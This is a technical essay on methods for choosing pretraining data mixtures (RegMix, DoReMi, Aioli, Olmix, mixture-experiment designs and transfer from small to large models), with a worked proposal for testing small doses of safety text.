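Liu and colleagues took a different route in *RegMix*. They trained 512 proxies, each on its own random mixture of 17 Pile sources, and fitted a regression from the shares to a measured outcome. Each proxy had a nominal one million parameters, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and trained on one billion tokens. (In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues report that the public code builds models closer to 15 million.)

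Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of regression to predict the loss on Pile-CC. One was linear, with a penalty on large coefficients, and the other was LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and so assumes no particular formula. They wanted this flexibility because, when they plotted each source's loss against its own share on logarithmic axes, only a few sources, such as synthetic mathematics problems, came close to a straight line.

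A fitted regression can score a million simulated mixtures in under ten seconds on an ordinary processor. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in any single prediction. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of the averaged mixture.

They also trained 64 models of that size on other mixtures as a check. The trees' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual order of those models, compared with 0.88 for the linear regression. The model trained on the chosen mixture had a lower loss than all 64. Its average score over the 13 tasks in both comparisons works out to 49.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the 64 and 43.7 for the worst.

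Liu and colleagues expected loss on Wikipedia to predict task performance best, since many of the tasks draw on it. Across the 64 models, loss on Pile-CC was the better predictor for most tasks. Its correlation with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, was close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the web pages in Pile-CC cover so many subjects.

The finding also weakens the case for elaborate methods on these tasks. The table gives average scores over 14 tasks for one-billion-parameter models.

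| Mixture | Average score | Computation to find the mixture (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pile default | 45.1 | none |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | none |
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Training only on web pages did as well as DoReMi and nearly as well as RegMix. In a second evaluation, which averaged five runs on nine tasks, RegMix scored 41.5, web pages alone 41.2 and DoReMi 41.1. All three clearly beat the default mixture, which scored 39.5, but the differences among them are about as large as the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues had to rescale its published weights after copyright problems removed five of the Pile's sources.

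These tasks mostly test common sense and reading. The one-billion-parameter models scored near chance on MMLU and close to zero on school mathematics problems, so the experiment can't show how much code or mathematics data would have helped.

### Two methods, two answers for a small source

The mixtures differ most in the small sources. These are the shares Liu and colleagues list for some of the 17 sources:

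| Source | Pile default | DoReMi | RegMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC web pages | 14.2% | 74.3% | 87.0% |
| Wikipedia | 11.7% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| PubMed abstracts | 10.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| GitHub code | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.9% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

DoReMi raised the share of philosophy papers more than tenfold and hardly changed the share of Ubuntu chat logs. RegMix removed almost all of the philosophy papers and raised the share of chat logs about sevenfold. The evidence about philosophy papers also conflicts within *RegMix*. In the linear regression, a larger share of them was associated with lower loss on every other source, but the mixture from the tree-based model contains practically none.

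Part of the disagreement comes from the objectives. DoReMi's objective includes the loss on philosophy papers. The RegMix search minimized only the loss on web pages, so philosophy papers could be included only if they made web pages easier to predict. A developer who added alignment documents as an eighteenth source would have to choose between the same kinds of objective, and that choice could move the recommended share of alignment documents from several percent to zero.

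Unlike DoReMi, RegMix can use any number as the outcome. Liu and colleagues could have used a benchmark score instead of the loss on web pages. A safety team could in principle use the rate of misaligned answers, but only if the proxy models were large enough to answer the questions coherently.

### Are these methods better than equal shares?

In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues compared several methods with a baseline that gives every source an equal share and needs no extra runs. They trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of two, three or seven sources from SlimPajama, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), averaged over the sources. The last two columns below show the change in perplexity from equal shares, so negative numbers are improvements.

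| Method | Extra runs | Better than equal shares | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten tested mixtures | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Exponential law | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | one per source | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

To find out why the older methods were so erratic, Chen and colleagues rewrote them all in one form. Methods that adjust the shares during training behave as if the loss on source i changed in a straight line with the shares pⱼ used in the next stretch of training:

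next lossᵢ = current lossᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on source j lowers the loss on source i. The methods estimate it differently. Skill-It trains a separate model on each source and records how much the loss on every other source falls. DoGE checks whether the training updates from two sources point the same way. DoReMi uses each source's excess loss and sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j differ, in effect assuming that text from one source never helps a model predict another.

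Chen and colleagues then measured the true relationship by briefly training on many different mixtures from the same starting point. The shared form was adequate, since straight lines fitted well, with an average R² of 0.95, and the exponential law fitted full runs with an R² of 0.99. But the values of A that the methods used often differed greatly from the fitted ones. Methods whose values were closer to the fitted ones tended to improve more on equal shares, and this relationship explained about half of the variation in improvement (R² of 0.49).

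Their own method, Aioli, estimates A while the model trains. It divides the run into rounds and uses part of each round for short bursts of training, each concentrated on one source. It solves for A from the changes in loss, then multiplies each share pⱼ by exp(η Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ) and rescales the shares to sum to one. A source gains weight if it lowers the total loss, even when most of the reduction is in the loss on other sources.

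The test put some of the older methods at a disadvantage. The runs with two or three sources lasted only about 80 million tokens. The test also measured an equally weighted average over the sources, for which equal shares are a natural choice, while DoReMi aims to improve the worst source. Chen and colleagues also think the exponential law did badly on seven sources because ten runs were too few to fit it. Still, the results show that a sophisticated method can do worse than no method, which is a good reason to include a run with equal or natural shares in any sweep.

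### Which design choices matter?

Chen later worked with a different team on *Olmix*, the framework behind the pretraining mixture of Olmo 3. The team noticed that developers who fit a regression to small runs disagreed about nearly every detail. RegMix used 512 runs for 17 sources, while Ye and colleagues used 20 for seven. Each group preferred a different regression and reported that it fitted well. Chen's team therefore varied one choice at a time, mostly on web text divided into 24 topics, and trained one-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures.

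The outcome was the average score on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. Each task's score was the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length, in bits per byte, so lower is better.

They first tested how many small runs are enough. With m sources, their preferred regression needs at least m + 1 runs to have a unique solution. They tried one to five times that minimum for 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics, and repeated the test with three random seeds. The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on m. It was close to zero at three times the minimum, so they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs, which is 75 for 24 topics. Earlier researchers had assumed the number would grow with the square of m.

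The number of runs also explains much of the disagreement about regressions. With 25 runs, a version of the BiMix power law fitted best. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well, so it suited Liu and colleagues, who had 512. From 75 runs upwards the best fit came from a log-linear model adapted from the exponential law of Ye and colleagues:

predicted outcome for task i = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

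This form also led to the best large model when *Olmix* compared all the regressions on 128 runs. Liu and colleagues had not tried it. They compared trees with a plain linear regression, which cannot fit a curve.

Fitting a separate regression to each task predicted untested mixtures better than fitting one to the average score, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.87, even though single tasks are noisier. The large model also reached 0.765 bits per byte instead of 0.774. Code tasks and common-sense tasks respond to different sources, and a single exponential can't fit both. For safety data, this suggests fitting any measure of behaviour separately from the measures of ability, and combining them only when choosing the mixture.

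The last step is the search. Because the log-linear model is convex, a standard solver can find its exact minimum. That minimum had the best predicted score but did not produce the best large model, since the search also exploits errors in the regression. The results improved when the team added a penalty for moving away from the natural shares qⱼ, which are proportional to the amount of text available:

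minimise: average predicted outcome + 0.05 × Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

They also capped how often the mixture could repeat any source.

The penalty slightly discourages raising the share of a rare source. Suppose safety text makes up 0.1% of the available text and a developer considers raising it to 1%, shrinking everything else in proportion. The penalty would be about 0.0007 bits per byte. If the developer had added one measure of behaviour to the 52 tasks, with equal weight and on a similar scale, the safety text would have to improve that measure by about 0.037 to outweigh the penalty. If no task measured behaviour, the penalty would push the share back towards 0.1% unless the safety text helped with mathematics, code or question answering.

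### Adding a source to a settled mixture

Developers rarely choose a mixture only once, because they keep adding, removing and revising datasets. When the datasets change, a method in *Olmix* freezes the proportions among the unchanged sources and treats them as a single block. If three old sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new search gives the block 40% and a new source 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

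Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a new mixture after each of five updates, the last of which left 64 sources. Searching again from scratch each time took 832 small runs and improved the average outcome by 12.2% over natural shares. Freezing all the unchanged proportions took 216 runs and gave 11.6%. Searching again over only some of the old sources took 272 runs and gave 12.0%. The best mixture reached the final performance of natural shares after about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000, a 3.05-fold reduction in training text. The percentages measure improvement in bits per byte on correct answers, which doesn't translate directly into test scores.

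The researchers also proved a bound on how much freezing can worsen the results, assuming the log-linear law holds exactly. The effect is small if the new source makes up only a small share of the best new mixture, or if the old and new sources affect different tasks. Safety text at 1% would meet the first condition. A developer could therefore settle the mixture of web text, code and mathematics first, and then vary only the share of safety text. The frozen mixture and the safety text would count as two sources, so the 3(m + 1) rule suggests about nine small runs. Nine would be enough only if behaviour followed the same kind of curve as the loss on correct answers, with no more noise.

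### A commercial example

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which builds models for programming, uses such a search. Poolside had set the mixture for its larger model, M.1, by hand, and found that it repeated valuable sources too often and divided the budget poorly. For XS.2, which has 33 billion parameters, Poolside built a tool called AutoMixer.

AutoMixer trains about 60 proxy models for each search. Each has roughly half a billion parameters and trains on about 60 billion tokens, so one search uses about 3.6 trillion tokens, although the proxies are far smaller than the target model. Their mixtures cover more than 50 groups of datasets and all lie within a fixed distance of a mixture that Poolside designed by hand. For each of five abilities (coding, mathematical reasoning, science knowledge, common sense and general knowledge), a separate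 non-linear regression then predicts benchmark scores. The search maximises a weighted sum of these predictions, minus a penalty for moving away from the hand-designed mixture.

For 50 groups, the *Olmix* rule would require about 150 runs. Poolside used fewer, but staying close to a mixture already known to work presumably limits the damage from a poor fit.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of the new mixture scored 43% higher on a Python test and 41% higher on school mathematics problems than one trained on the hand-made mixture. It also scored 39% higher on a coding benchmark that the search had not used, but 0.9% to 6.8% lower on four common-sense tests. Poolside calls these declines unsurprising given the objectives it chose. The final mixture contained 30.6% raw code, whereas RegMix, which targeted loss on web pages, had left out almost all code.

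The common-sense results show that this kind of search lowers performance somewhat on abilities with a low weight in exchange for gains elsewhere. None of the five abilities concerns how the model behaves, but pretraining may affect behavior too. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that mixtures relying on narrow or biased sources can complicate later safety training.

### Getting more from each small run

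RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses losses measured throughout each proxy's training to change the mixture during training. Its regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, the current loss and a candidate mixture. At each of five switch points, a search picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Developers can compute the whole schedule in advance, or choose each mixture during training using the large model's actual loss, corrected for model size.

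One-billion-parameter models averaged 47.9 with a schedule set in advance and 48.2 with live updates, using 128 proxies, a quarter of RegMix's number. Zhao and colleagues measured 47.4 for RegMix with all 512 proxies and 47.1 for DoReMi. Their method reached 48.4 with 512 proxies and live updates. The gains are modest but appear on most of the 13 tasks. The method still optimizes only the loss on Pile-CC, and they leave searches with several goals to future work.

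A more radical saving is to stop training proxies on mixtures at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, trained one model per source and then averaged the models' parameters. All the models started from the same base, and each continued on an even blend of its own source and general text. To imitate a mixture with shares α₁ to α_N, the researchers computed

parameters of the mixture model ≈ α₁Θ₁ + α₂Θ₂ + … + α_NΘ_N

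where Θᵢ stands for the parameters of the model trained on source i. The approximation relies on each model having moved only a little from the base, by about 10% on the measure they used. Once the component models exist, a new mixture costs only the time to test it, about 0.3 hours on one chip. Training a proxy on 2 billion tokens took 46.

Li and colleagues tested how closely the averaged models matched real ones. They trained 96 real models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens from a different mixture of seven sources, and compared the ranking of these models with the rankings from two kinds of proxy.

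| Proxies | Training tokens in total | Rank correlation | Rank correlation in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 averaged from 7 component models | 211 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Averaging matched the more compute-intensive proxies with about a sixth of the tokens. The last column shows that every method's correlation fell below 0.6 among the good mixtures, which a search has to tell apart. The chosen mixture improved as the number of averaged models rose from 56 to 224 but was worse at 448, which Li and colleagues attribute to the regression fitting noise.

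Li and colleagues also repeated the ranking test with the text divided into 15 sources. Averaging still worked about as well as the proxies that take more compute. But a finer division leaves many sources with very small shares, and it is hard to estimate how changing such a share affects the final model. They conclude that "the optimized ratios of such small categories may be less meaningful", and a set of alignment documents at 1% of the mixture would be such a category.

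## Which mixtures should the small runs test?

Liu and colleagues drew their mixtures for *RegMix* at random, and other developers used grids. Few of them explained their choice, as Chen and colleagues noticed while preparing *Olmix*. The choice matters because each mixture requires a training run, and some mixtures are much more informative than others. Statisticians have worked on this problem since Henry Scheffé's 1958 paper "Experiments with Mixtures". John Cornell's textbook on the subject has the same title, and *Mixture Experiments in R Using mixexp* (Lawson and Willden, 2016) is a short introduction with worked examples.

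### Formulas for shares that sum to one

An ordinary regression has an intercept, which is the predicted outcome when every variable is zero. In a mixture the shares can't all be zero, so an intercept has nothing to describe. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, shows how it drops out. Since the shares sum to one, multiplying the intercept β₀ by their sum changes nothing:

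β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_Kx_K = β₀(x₁ + … + x_K) + β₁x₁ + … + β_Kx_K = (β₀ + β₁)x₁ + … + (β₀ + β_K)x_K

Each source's coefficient absorbs the intercept, which leaves a weighted sum of the shares. This is Scheffé's first-order model, the simplest one that Mao and Du use. A source's coefficient is the predicted outcome for a model trained on that source alone. The lowest predicted loss is therefore always at a single source, so the first-order model can't explain why mixing helps.

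Scheffé's second-order model adds the product of every pair of shares:

outcome = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i<j} βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

It doesn't need squares. Goos, Jones and Syafitri, in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, point out that

xᵢ² = xᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} xᵢxⱼ

so a square is already a combination of terms in the formula.

The interaction coefficient βᵢⱼ measures how far a blend of two sources departs from their weighted average. NIST reproduces an example from Cornell in which plastics were blended into yarn and the yarn's elongation was measured. The fitted values were 11.7 for pure polyethylene and 9.4 for pure polystyrene, so averaging predicts 10.55 for an equal blend. Their interaction coefficient was 19.0, which adds 19.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 and raises the prediction to 15.3. Polystyrene and polypropylene had a coefficient of −9.6, so the prediction for an equal blend of those two is 2.4 below their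 average. When the outcome is loss, a negative coefficient is desirable because it means the blend's loss is lower than the weighted average.

A fit with one term for each source and one for each pair of sources has K + K(K − 1)/2 terms for K sources. That is 10 terms for four sources and 17 + 136 = 153 for the 17 sources in *RegMix*. An ordinary fit requires at least as many different mixtures as terms.

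### Where the most informative mixtures lie

Let f(x) be the list of terms for a mixture x, meaning its shares followed by their products. Stack these lists in a matrix X with one row per run, and let M = XᵀX, which statisticians call the information matrix. If every run has independent noise with variance σ², then

uncertainty of the fitted coefficients (covariance matrix) = σ² M⁻¹

variance of the prediction for mixture x = σ² f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

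Neither formula contains the outcomes, so a developer can use both to compare designs before training any model. The value of σ² isn't needed for this comparison because it is the same for every design.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which gives the smallest joint region of uncertainty for the coefficients. It suits a developer who wants to know the effect of each source. An I-optimal design minimizes the average of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over all permitted mixtures, so it suits a developer who wants to predict the results of untested mixtures.

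Both criteria favour extreme mixtures. When any mixture is allowed, the D-optimal design for the first-order model trains each proxy on a single source. For the second-order model, it uses single sources and equal blends of two, with the same number of runs at each. Goos and colleagues report that, with four sources, the I-optimal weights on those same points put about 78% of the runs on two-source blends, compared with 60% in the D-optimal design.

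Testing extreme mixtures is efficient when the outcome changes in a straight line as one share rises from zero to a cap. Putting half the runs at zero and half at the cap then measures the slope as precisely as three times as many runs spread evenly across the range. But runs at only two points can't show whether the relationship is a straight line.

### A new analysis of the *RegMix* runs

Mao and Du applied these methods to the 512 proxy runs that Liu and colleagues had published. Adding all 136 pairwise interactions improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. They then refitted the model with a penalty on coefficient size that sets weak coefficients to zero. This left 63 interactions, 51 of which lowered the loss.

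The four strongest interactions all lower the loss. They pair Pile-CC, the collection of web pages, with scientific preprints (−2.62), full-text biomedical articles (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and GitHub code (−2.24). Mao and Du conclude that web text complements specialised text.

The identity for squares allows a simpler explanation, that web text has diminishing returns. *RegMix* targeted the loss on Pile-CC itself, and such a loss tends to fall steeply as the first web pages enter the mixture and then level off. An ordinary regression would represent this bend with a positive coefficient on the square of the web share. Scheffé's formula has no squares, so the same bend appears as a negative interaction between web text and every other source. Pile-CC's seven strongest negative interactions are fairly close together, between −1.78 and −2.62, as diminishing returns from web text alone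 would produce. An interaction between safety text and another source could likewise reflect diminishing returns from just one of them.

Mao and Du also tested how well three models, all fitted to the smallest proxies, ranked held-out mixtures. The table gives the rank correlations at each model size.

| Fitted model | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
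| Second-order Scheffé, 80 terms | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The trees did better at the two smaller sizes. At one billion parameters, with only 64 mixtures to rank, the confidence intervals of the second-order model and the trees overlap, so neither is clearly ahead. The first-order model already recovers most of the ranking.

To find out whether fewer runs would have been enough, Mao and Du computed designs of 160 to 512 runs that keep the average prediction variance low under both Scheffé models. Most shares in these designs are 0, and the rest cluster around 0.5 and 1. Random designs with 512 runs had 12 to 14 times the average prediction variance of the optimal design of that size. In a ranking test, about 350 well-chosen runs matched the original 512.

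This last result comes from a simulation, and nobody trained those 350 models. Mao and Du generated noisy outcomes from the second-order surface they had fitted to the *RegMix* data, then checked how well a new fit ranked the billion-parameter mixtures. The design was built to estimate this kind of surface, so the test couldn't reveal a wrong formula. Real runs with shares of only 0, 0.5 and 1 might not reveal one either, because a parabola passes exactly through any three points. NIST's handbook advises adding mixtures from the interior when the aim is to predict outcomes there.

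### Why such a design fails for a source below 2%

Suppose a developer adds safety text as an eighteenth source and will never let it exceed 2% of the mixture. In a design of this kind, its share is almost always 0, 50% or 100%. Only 0 is within the developer's range, so the prediction for 1% comes from a curve drawn between 0 and 50%.

The error can be very large. Suppose the effect of safety text on behaviour, as a fraction of its maximum, is 1 − exp(−s/0.005), where s is the text's share of the mixture. The model would show 86% of the full effect at a 1% share, and practically all of it at 50% and 100%. The parabola through the results at 0%, 50% and 100% is 3s − 2s², which predicts only 3% of the full effect at 1%. The developer would wrongly conclude that small shares hardly work.

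Random mixtures around the natural sizes give a small source realistic shares, but these vary so little that its coefficient is mostly extrapolation. In Mao and Du's analysis, a collection of emails from the energy company Enron had the lowest first-order coefficient, so it appeared to be the best single source for predicting web pages. The next four lowest coefficients also belonged to sources that each make up less than 1% of the Pile. Mao and Du warn against treating these coefficients as estimates of what a model trained on one source would achieve. The penalty may partly explain the low values, since it pulls coefficients towards zero, and a coefficient that is too low barely worsens the fit when the source's share is always small. A tiny set of alignment documents could look valuable for the same reason.

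### Restricting the region

Manufacturers have long faced this problem with minor ingredients. Minitab's *What is a pseudo-component?* gives the example of a cake mix that cannot contain more than 5% baking powder. The usual remedy is to set lower and upper limits for every ingredient, which restricts the mixtures to a smaller, many-sided region inside the simplex. In 1966, McLean and Anderson proposed testing the region's corners, which they called extreme vertices, and, if necessary, the centres of its edges and faces.

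The region can have many corners. Lawson and Willden describe a product with eight ingredients, two of them limited to 5%, whose region had 182 corners. The experimenters, Snee and Marquardt, could do only 20 runs, so they chose a D-optimal set of 16 corners and ran the centre four times.

Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) applied this idea to language models in *LinMix*. They capped each source at the share that the target run could reach without repeating text, then designed the proxy mixtures in pairs. For the first proxy in each pair, they put the sources in random order and gave each its full cap until the shares reached 100%. The second proxy used the reverse order. In each mixture, every source is either at its cap or absent, except for one that takes whatever share is left.

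Baniecki and colleagues compared these corners with random mixtures on web text divided into 288 narrow sources, using 1,024 proxies for each design. The usual random settings failed because nearly all the mixtures broke a cap. Settings that kept mixtures within the caps made them so similar that no regression predicted the results well, with rank correlations of 0.39 at best. With the corner design, a plain linear model did as well as the best nonlinear one. They then trained billion-parameter target models. On HellaSwag, the mixture from the corner design scored 61.5%, against 55.0% for the better of *RegMix* and *Olmix*. With only 24 sources the gap was small, at 56.8% against 56.3%. They trained just one target model per mixture, but these results come from real training runs, unlike those from the 350-run simulation.

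For safety text, though, a corner design compares only two doses. The linear model's recommendation is also a corner, so a developer who caps safety text at 2% will almost always get an answer of either zero or the 2% they chose in advance. Baniecki and colleagues also offer a version with diminishing returns, but the developer has to choose the shape of the curve because the runs don't measure it.

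Narrow limits also make the coefficients hard to estimate and to read. If safety text varies only between 0 and 2%, its Scheffé coefficient describes a model trained on nothing else, 50 times beyond the range. An error of one point in the measured effect of 2% becomes an error of about 50 points in the coefficient. Experimenters therefore rescale the shares into pseudo-components, usually by subtracting each lower limit Lᵢ and dividing by what remains:

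xᵢ′ = (xᵢ − Lᵢ) / (1 − ΣⱼLⱼ)

Rescaling helps only partly when one range is much narrower than the others. If web text must make up at least 55%, code 10% and mathematics 5%, then 30% remains, and the rescaled safety share still runs only from 0 to 0.067. According to Stat-Ease's *Additional Mixture Design Topics*, a guide to software for such experiments, the Scheffé model becomes difficult to fit when the permitted ranges differ widely. The guide's alternative is a slack-variable model, which omits one ingredient from the formula and lets it make up the remainder. For pretraining, web text is the natural ingredient to omit. The developer can then divide the safety share by its maximum, 0.02, so that the dose runs from 0 to 1. This makes the coefficients readable but adds no information about untested doses.

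### Raising one source while the rest keep their ratios

A developer also has to decide what the safety text displaces. As Minitab's *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space* explains, a change in one ingredient together with the changes that offset it amounts to a direction through the region. The statistician David Cox proposed in 1971 that the other ingredients keep their ratios to one another. If a reference mixture has shares r₁ to r_K, and source i moves from rᵢ to s, each of the others becomes

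xⱼ = rⱼ × (1 − s) / (1 − rᵢ)

If the reference mixture is 70% web text, 20% code, 10% mathematics and no safety text, raising the safety share to 2% and shrinking the other sources in proportion gives 68.6% web text, 19.6% code, 9.8% mathematics and 2% safety text. *Olmix* scales sources the same way when it freezes the proportions among old sources and adds a new one.

In the first-order model, this move changes the outcome by s times the difference between the safety coefficient and the reference mixture's predicted outcome. The change therefore shows the effect of safety text relative to an average sample of everything else. *A Note Comparing Component-Slope, Scheffé, and Cox Parameterizations of the Linear Mixture* (Piepel, 2006) proposes reporting the slope along this direction instead of the difference between the pure ingredient and the reference. The slope is more useful for a source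 that will never come near 100%. The documentation for the statistics program JMP (2026) defines the effect as the change in the prediction between the ingredient's minimum and maximum, here 0 and 2%.

A food experiment that Lawson and Willden reproduce shows how much such an effect can depend on other conditions. The experimenters made low-fat mayonnaise from two starches and up to 5.5% stabiliser. Two recipes had the starches in the same two-to-one ratio, one without stabiliser and one with the maximum. When the heat exchanger was at its low temperature, the stabiliser cut viscosity roughly in half, from 4,560 to 1,900 at one flow rate and from 3,990 to 2,160 at the other. At the high temperature, the stabiliser raised viscosity slightly. These are single batches, but they suggest that the effect of a dose measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In pretraining,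 the conditions include the model's size and the length of the run.

### A small design for four sources

The table below uses illustrative numbers to show a workable experiment that combines these remedies. It mixes web text, code and mathematics with a safety source that ranges from 0 to 2%. Every run has the same length, and repeats of a mixture differ only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the text. The second column gives the ratio among the three ordinary sources, which stays fixed as safety text is added.

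| Runs | Web : code : mathematics | Safety share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 70 : 20 : 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Dose curve | 70 : 20 : 10 | 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 3 at each dose |
| Corners | 85 : 10 : 5, 75 : 10 : 15, 65 : 30 : 5, 55 : 30 : 15 | 0 and 2% | 1 of each |
| Check | 63 : 25 : 12 | 0.7% | 3 |

That makes 32 runs. If each uses 10 billion tokens, the total is 320 billion, less than the 500 billion in a single pretraining run by Tice and colleagues. The models are also smaller, though they must still be able to answer questions about behaviour. The largest dose is then 200 million tokens, so a collection of that size is enough to avoid repetition.

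The baseline uses six control runs because every dose is compared with it, so an error in the baseline would shift all the estimated effects. The spread among the six runs is also the first measure of noise between seeds. Together with the other repeated mixtures, these runs give 17 degrees of freedom for estimating that noise.

The dose runs follow Cox's direction and show the shape of the curve. Each dose is double the one before, so three of the five are at or below 0.5%. In the invented example above, the five doses would produce 22%, 39%, 63%, 86% and 98% of the full effect. Five equal steps up to 2% would miss most of the rise, because they would start at 0.4%, where the effect is already more than half its full size. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the control has to be a separate group.

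With three runs at a dose and six controls, the standard error of the difference is √(1/3 + 1/6), or about 0.71, times the standard deviation between seeds. The design would usually detect an effect twice that standard deviation. For example, if the rate of misaligned answers had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seeds, the design would usually detect a change of about 4 points. Comparing one treated run with one control would require an effect twice as large and would give no estimate of the noise.

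The corner runs vary code and mathematics at both ends of the safety range. They measure how those sources affect ability and test whether safety text has a different effect in a mixture rich in code. The standard error of the second comparison is 1.4 times the noise between seeds, so the runs would detect only a large difference.

A developer could fit the results with a slack-variable formula. Let c and m be the shares of code and mathematics within the ordinary text:

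outcome = a + b₁(c − 0.2) + b₂(m − 0.1) + g(s) + (s/0.02) × [d₁(c − 0.2) + d₂(m − 0.1)]

Here a is the baseline, g(s) is the dose curve with g(0) = 0, and d₁ and d₂ describe how the effect of safety text changes with the rest of the mixture. The developer would fit the formula once for behaviour and once for each ability, leaving out the three check runs. Those runs test the fit at a dose and a ratio that no other run used, so a large prediction error would mean that the curve or the formula is wrong.

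With only 12 runs, a developer could drop the corners and the check, keep four controls, and run two seeds each at 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The standard error for each dose would rise to 0.87 times the noise between seeds, and the curve would be measured at only one ratio of web text, code and mathematics.

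## Does the best mixture for a small model stay best for a large one?

A sweep on small models is only useful if its results carry over to the target model. A larger model has a lower loss on almost any mixture, so developers rely on the ranking of the mixtures rather than the losses themselves. Liu and colleagues built RegMix on the assumption of rank invariance, which means that if one mixture beats another in small models trained briefly, it also does so in large models trained for longer.

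Researchers train some mixtures at both model sizes and report a rank correlation, which can be high even if the best mixture changes. If all possible mixtures ranked in the same order at both sizes, the best mixture would be the same too, but no experiment can establish that the full rankings match.

Mixtures can rank in the same or nearly the same order at two model sizes even when the best mixture differs. Suppose there are two sources, and the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best share of one of them. A sweep tests shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If the best share is 22% for the small model and 28% for the large one, the six mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes, so the rank correlation is 1. If the best share moves from 25% to 35%, the correlation is still 0.89, because the worst mixtures are the same at both sizes. A modest move may also matter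 little, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. In the second case, training the large model with a share of 25% instead of 35% would add only about a fortieth as much loss as training it with a share of 100%.

### Where the order held

*RegMix* predicted the ranking of mixtures almost as accurately for models with one billion parameters as for models the size of its proxies, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 between predicted and actual rankings. Training each proxy on more than about 0.25 billion tokens hardly improved the correlation, and 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better rankings than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each.

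However, the conditions were favourable. The only outcome measured was loss on web pages, and many of the mixtures were easy to tell apart because a source's share ranged from almost zero to almost 100%.

*Domain2Vec* (Zhang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can choose a mixture without training any proxies. A classifier sorts samples of each dataset into 260 kinds of text, and the method picks the shares that make the training text most similar to the validation text. The method relies on rank invariance for its choice to suit models of any size. To check this, Zhang and colleagues mixed two collections of text in steps of 20 percentage points and trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The best share varied greatly between validation sets, but for any one set the mixtures ranked almost the same at both sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The experiment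 tested the same six shares as the example above, so it could easily have missed a shift of several points in the best share.

A mixture tuned on a smaller model also worked well on a larger one in a midtraining test. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tuned a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction examples and other text on a model with 8 billion parameters, then used it for a model with 16 billion. The mixture did better than one their data team had tuned by hand. When they repeated the search halfway through training, they got nearly the same mixture. But both models use only 1.4 billion parameters for each token, so they are more alike than their total sizes suggest.

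### Very small proxies and several outcomes

In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues directly tested how small a proxy can be. They trained proxies and one-billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures, then ranked the mixtures at each model size by average score on the 52 tasks. The rank correlation with the targets was only 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters, but at least 0.89 for proxies with 15 million or more. This fits the RegMix results, since the proxies there were probably closer to 15 million parameters. The *Olmix* proxies and targets were all trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

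Even with a correlation of 0.9, the order of closely matched mixtures can change between small and large models. Chen and colleagues fitted separate regressions for mathematics, code and question answering, which predicted small-model results better than a single regression on the average. The mixtures chosen this way were also better for 30-million-parameter models. The advantage disappeared at one billion parameters, where the mixture from the separate regressions reached 0.777 bits per byte and the one from the single regression reached 0.774 (lower is better). Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the transfer from small to large models, which is also one of their reasons for penalising mixtures far from the natural shares.

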